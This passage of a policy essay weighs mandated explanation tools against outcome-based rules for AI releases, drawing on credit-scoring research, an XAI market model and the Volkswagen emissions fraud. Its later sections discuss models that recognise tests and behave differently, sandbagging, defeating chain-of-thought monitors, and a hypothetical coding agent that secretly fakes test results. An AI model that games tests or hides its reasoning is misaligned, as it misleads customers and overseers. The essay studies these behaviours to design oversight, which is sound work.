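If the explanation covers past defaults, the regulator can correct the average score but not the effect of having a credit line. If the disagreement is 10 points, applicants with credit lines score 5 points too low and the others 5 points too high. This is still better than the scorecard, but if the disagreement is 30 points, the errors grow to 15 points and the ban is better. An explanation that covers credit lines removes the error in both cases, because it lets the regulator control the only feature in dispute.

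Past defaults might well explain more of the lender's scores overall, so many explanation tools would pick them, because these tools try to summarise a model's average behaviour. But the regulator already agrees with the lender about past defaults and learns nothing useful from seeing them. The best explanation covers the features where the company's interests differ from the public's. If the concern is unequal treatment, the regulator should look at the features that best predict a person's group, even if they predict repayment poorly.

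Blattner and colleagues tested this on credit records, training on over 200,000 borrowers and more than 500 features. Without regulation, the lender would be 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. A general explanation reduced the difference to 0.9 points, and a targeted one reduced it to nearly zero. Restricting the lender to a very simple model left a difference of 3.5 points and made the predictions considerably worse. In this test, both the lender and the regulator did better with a well-supervised complex model than with a ban on complex models.

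A ban on complex models can create a disagreement. Suppose a company designs a disease test for patients in general, while a hospital cares only about its own, older patients. If both agree on each patient's true risk, a sufficiently complex model can predict that risk accurately for everyone. A simple model has to compromise between patients, and the company will choose a compromise that suits the general population rather than the hospital's patients. This result assumes there is enough data to fit the complex model well.

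These results depend on the regulator knowing where its interests differ from the company's and being able to check that the explanation describes the model the company really uses. If the regulator is worried about race but the real problem is age, an explanation perfectly targeted at race will not reveal it, and a flaw that nobody expects is even harder to find.

The theorem does not apply directly to chatbots, because nobody can write a developer's or a regulator's ideal chatbot as a formula. But its practical lesson probably carries over. A reviewer would learn more from an explanation aimed at something the developer would rather not find, such as the model behaving well only when it recognises a test, than from a general map of the model's features.

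### When full explanations hurt customers

Explanations can also affect competition between companies. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, imagine two firms that sell a product such as AI-based lending. Each customer gets a benefit of

*u* = *V* + *θq* − *p* − *t*(1 − *ξ*)|*x* − *e*|

where *V* is the basic value of the product, *q* its quality, *θ* how much the customer cares about quality, and *p* the price. The last part is the cost of a poorly suited explanation. It depends on the distance between the kind of explanation that suits the customer, *x*, and the kind the firm offers, *e*. The level of explanation, *ξ*, runs from 0 for none to 1 for a full explanation, and *t* is how much a bad fit bothers people.

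Suppose *t* is $20 and the firms offer opposite kinds of explanation. A customer perfectly suited to one firm would lose $20 by switching if *ξ* were 0, $10 if it were 0.5, and nothing if it were 1. Full explanations make the firms interchangeable in this respect, so they have to compete on price. This can help customers, but in some cases the firms' profits fall below zero and they leave the market. Everyone is then worse off, including the people the rule was meant to help.

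A rule that requires full explanations can fail in this way only when *βt* is above 4/9, where *β* is the cost of quality and *t* is how much customers care about explanations. This means that quality is expensive or that customers care a lot about explanations. The second condition is a problem for supporters of a mandate, since they would most want one where customers care.

The paper's findings are more favorable to regulation than its title suggests. Mohammadi and colleagues find that a mandate generally leaves society as a whole at least as well off as an optional scheme would, provided the regulator chooses the right level of explanation. A mandate does harm when it requires full explanations in the wrong market. It is also the only policy they consider that always gives both firms' customers the same level of explanation while achieving the greatest total benefit.

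The model also oddly assumes that customers prefer the firm whose kind of explanation suits them even at *ξ* = 0, when neither firm explains anything. The result that explanations make firms more alike depends on this assumption, and it concerns explanations that companies give to customers. Showing evidence to an assessor before release does not make a developer interchangeable with its competitors, so the paper gives little reason to object to explanation tools in release reviews.

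The paper is more relevant to whether companies need to be forced to provide explanations. In one version of its model without regulation, both firms choose an explanation level of 1 − 1/(36*βt*), which is about 97% of a full explanation if *βt* is 1. They hold back the rest, even though explaining costs them nothing, because differing slightly from each other protects their profits.

### The case for judging results

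The alternative is to set a limit on risk and let developers decide how to show that they have met it. This also depends on four claims:

1. The harm a model causes is what matters.
2. Testers can measure that harm, or something that predicts it well, before release.
3. Regulators can check the measurement.
4. Companies would game a tool named in law, or the tool would become obsolete.

Amodei's 2026 proposal largely follows this approach. So does The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI*, which argues that elected leaders should decide how much risk to tolerate and leave the evaluation to technical experts.

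People who are denied a loan or lose a job may want to challenge the decision or do better next time, so a reason is valuable to them even if the model behind the decision is accurate. The claim that only harm matters is much easier to accept for the release of a general-purpose model, because someone injured in a cyberattack gains little from learning which internal features helped the attacker.

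### Harms too rare to measure

Testers can measure common harms directly, but a catastrophe may be too rare to measure this way. If one advanced model were used for 50 years without a catastrophe, the annual risk could still be as high as about 6% (the 95% upper bound). Few people would accept that risk, and no developer can wait 50 years before releasing a model.

Amodei's comparison with aviation shows how other engineers deal with this. Under American guidance for airliners, catastrophic failures of a system should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. To demonstrate that by testing alone, a manufacturer would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night over 340 years. Manufacturers therefore test individual parts and use their understanding of how the aircraft works to calculate how failures could combine,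 so outcome tests are only part of the evidence.

AI developers do not understand their models very well, so they rely on proxies. For biological misuse, these include red-team hours and uplift on harmless substitute tasks. These proxies are useful because experts know roughly which steps an attacker must complete. A safeguard that blocks most of those steps probably lowers the risk, even if nobody can calculate the remaining risk.

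A flaw with a hidden trigger has no comparable proxy. Suppose a model sabotages its work only when it controls real money, and no test gives it real money. No number of tests will reveal the flaw, because none of them can trigger it. The usual calculation of an upper bound on the failure rate fails here because it assumes that the tests resemble real use. Such flaws are the best reason to want tools that look inside a model, although a reviewer who finds nothing with today's tools cannot rule them out either.

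### What Volkswagen did to a test

Judging a product by its results can fail even when the results seem easy to measure, as with car exhaust. A regulator can set a pollution limit, run a car on rollers in a laboratory and measure what it emits, but Volkswagen cheated on this test for years. Software in its diesel cars detected the official test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position, and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides in normal driving. Around 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

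Laboratory tests accurately measured emissions from Volkswagen's cars, but only as the cars behaved in the laboratory. Advanced AI models can also recognise tests. In one respect the problem is worse with AI, because a developer may not know that its model behaves differently when tested and so can't disclose it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers knew what they had done.

American rules already required manufacturers to declare any software that changed how the pollution controls worked, but Volkswagen did not declare its software. An explanation supplied by the company was therefore no more trustworthy than the test result. Supporters of explanation tools could argue that an inspector who read the car's software would have found the trick, and they might be right.

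Better measurement exposed the fraud. Researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. When regulators questioned the results, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled some cars, but further tests still showed too much pollution. The regulators then refused to approve the next year's diesel models until the company could explain the difference. Volkswagen admitted the deception soon afterwards. Europe began introducing road tests for new models in 2017.

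The case therefore supports judging results only if regulators can measure them in conditions the company does not control and withhold approval when its answers don't make sense. In AI, the nearest equivalent to a road test is a sample of real use, or a test the model cannot distinguish from real use. This works for ordinary misbehaviour but is much less suitable for catastrophic misuse. A road test adds only a little pollution, whereas a regulator cannot let somebody build a weapon to see whether the safeguards stop them.

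### Tools that go out of date

Anthropic and others have warned against writing technical details into law too early. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* argues that standards should leave room for AI development to change because safety practices are still at an early stage. A Lawfare commentary similarly warns that definitions may not fit the next generation of models.

Chain-of-thought monitoring shows how quickly an explanation tool can become less effective. Monitoring a model's reasoning caught far more deliberate wrong answers from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-6 Astra. A law written for Sol that relied on such a monitor would have offered little protection against sandbagging by the next model. Companies could also undermine the monitor, intentionally or not, by training a model until its reasoning looked harmless.

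But a named outcome test can go out of date in the same way. If a law required a model to refuse 95% of a fixed list of harmful requests, developers could train it on similar requests and pass the test without making the model safer. Writing any fixed method into law carries this risk, which applies equally to benchmarks and explanation tools. A rule that states the required result and lets assessors update the method avoids much of this problem, though it gives them more discretion.

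### Five rules for one release

Regulators have several options between requiring a particular tool and leaving everything to the developer. Suppose a company wants to release a coding agent that customers will use over the internet. The agent has passed every safety test, but nobody at the company knows that in about one real task in 500, when it cannot make a customer's program work, it fakes the test results. It never does this when it recognises that it is being tested.

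A rule could require evidence of safety but leave the method open. The company could submit its clean test results, which would miss the flaw. It could also run a pilot with willing customers and independently rerun the agent's work on 1,500 real tasks. If the checks reliably exposed faked results, the pilot would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.998^1500). Whether the rule works therefore depends on whether the reviewer can reject the test results and ask for the pilot. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the evaluator in OpenAI's June 2026 proposal could not block a release, whereas the government could under Anthropic's. If nobody can block a release, the company has less reason to pay for an inconvenient pilot.

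Under another rule, the company may rely on an explanation tool only if the tool finds planted flaws at a stated rate. Suppose the minimum is 80% and an independent body plants flaws in 20 models. If the tool finds 19, its measured rate is 95%, but its true rate could still be about 78%. The tool would have to find all 20 to show with 95% confidence that it meets the minimum. With 100 models, finding 87 would be enough. The body would also need to include models without flaws, because otherwise a tool that flagged everything would pass.

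This rule would exclude tools that have never been shown to work, which is much better than requiring a tool because it is popular. But it would be expensive, because someone would have to build new flawed models for each generation and keep the flaws secret. It also cannot guarantee that the tool will find the coding agent's flaw. Planted flaws may be easier to detect than one that developed during ordinary training, and testing on 100 models with variations of the same few flaws provides much less evidence than testing on 100 models with different flaws.

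A rule that gives assessors access to the model's internals is more likely to work in this case. They could remove the signals linked to recognising a test, run the coding tasks again and see whether the agent starts to fake results. Blattner and colleagues' work supports this kind of targeted explanation because it focuses on where good test results are most likely to mislead. The assessors could change their methods as research improves, without waiting for a new law.

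Rudin describes a precedent from forensic science, in which a federal judge ordered New York City's medical examiner to disclose the source code of software that analysed mixtures of DNA. Accuracy problems then emerged, and the office eventually stopped using the software. Nobody had to decide in advance which explanation tool the experts should use. But AI models are much harder to read than source code, so assessors would need more time and skill. The company would also have to trust them with its most valuable secret. A draft federal bill described in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* could help companies trust assessors by having a government director license and oversee independent verification organisations.

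Requiring access for every model would also take too much time. The technology investor David Sacks objects that an approval agency would create long queues and put the United States at a disadvantage to China, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). His concern about queues is reasonable. If each review takes six weeks and the agency can do two at once, it can finish about 17 a year. If companies submit 40 models a year, the backlog will grow by about 23 annually.

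Setting stricter requirements for riskier models would shorten the queue, because only the most dangerous models would need the full review. But regulators would have to decide which models those are before anyone has reviewed them. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's proposal would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. Regulators could easily check these figures, and small companies would be exempt. But if the coding agent's developer earned $300 million from AI and spent $800 million on AI research and development, its model would also be exempt, however dangerous it was. Giving every large model a short, inexpensive test for dangerous abilities would be a better way to decide which ones need the full review.

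The coding agent might need only a moderate review anyway. Faked test results can cost customers a lot of money, but they are not catastrophic in themselves. If the agent could also control a power grid, a reviewer would have much more reason to demand access to its internals.

Lastly, the law could name a tool but give the requirement an expiry date. For example, it might require companies to monitor their models' chain of thought until the end of 2027, after which the requirement would lapse unless the legislature renewed it. This would be the easiest rule for a small agency to enforce, because an inspector would only have to check that the monitor is running. It would also make careless companies adopt a tool that careful ones already use.

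For the coding agent, the monitor would help only if the agent wrote about faking the results. The expiry date limits how long a useless requirement can last, but a new model could make the monitor unreliable long before the end of 2027. It would be safer for the requirement to lapse as soon as the monitor failed a planted-flaw test on a new model. But a regulator that can run such tests could use them to approve any tool that works, so it would have little reason to name one in the law.
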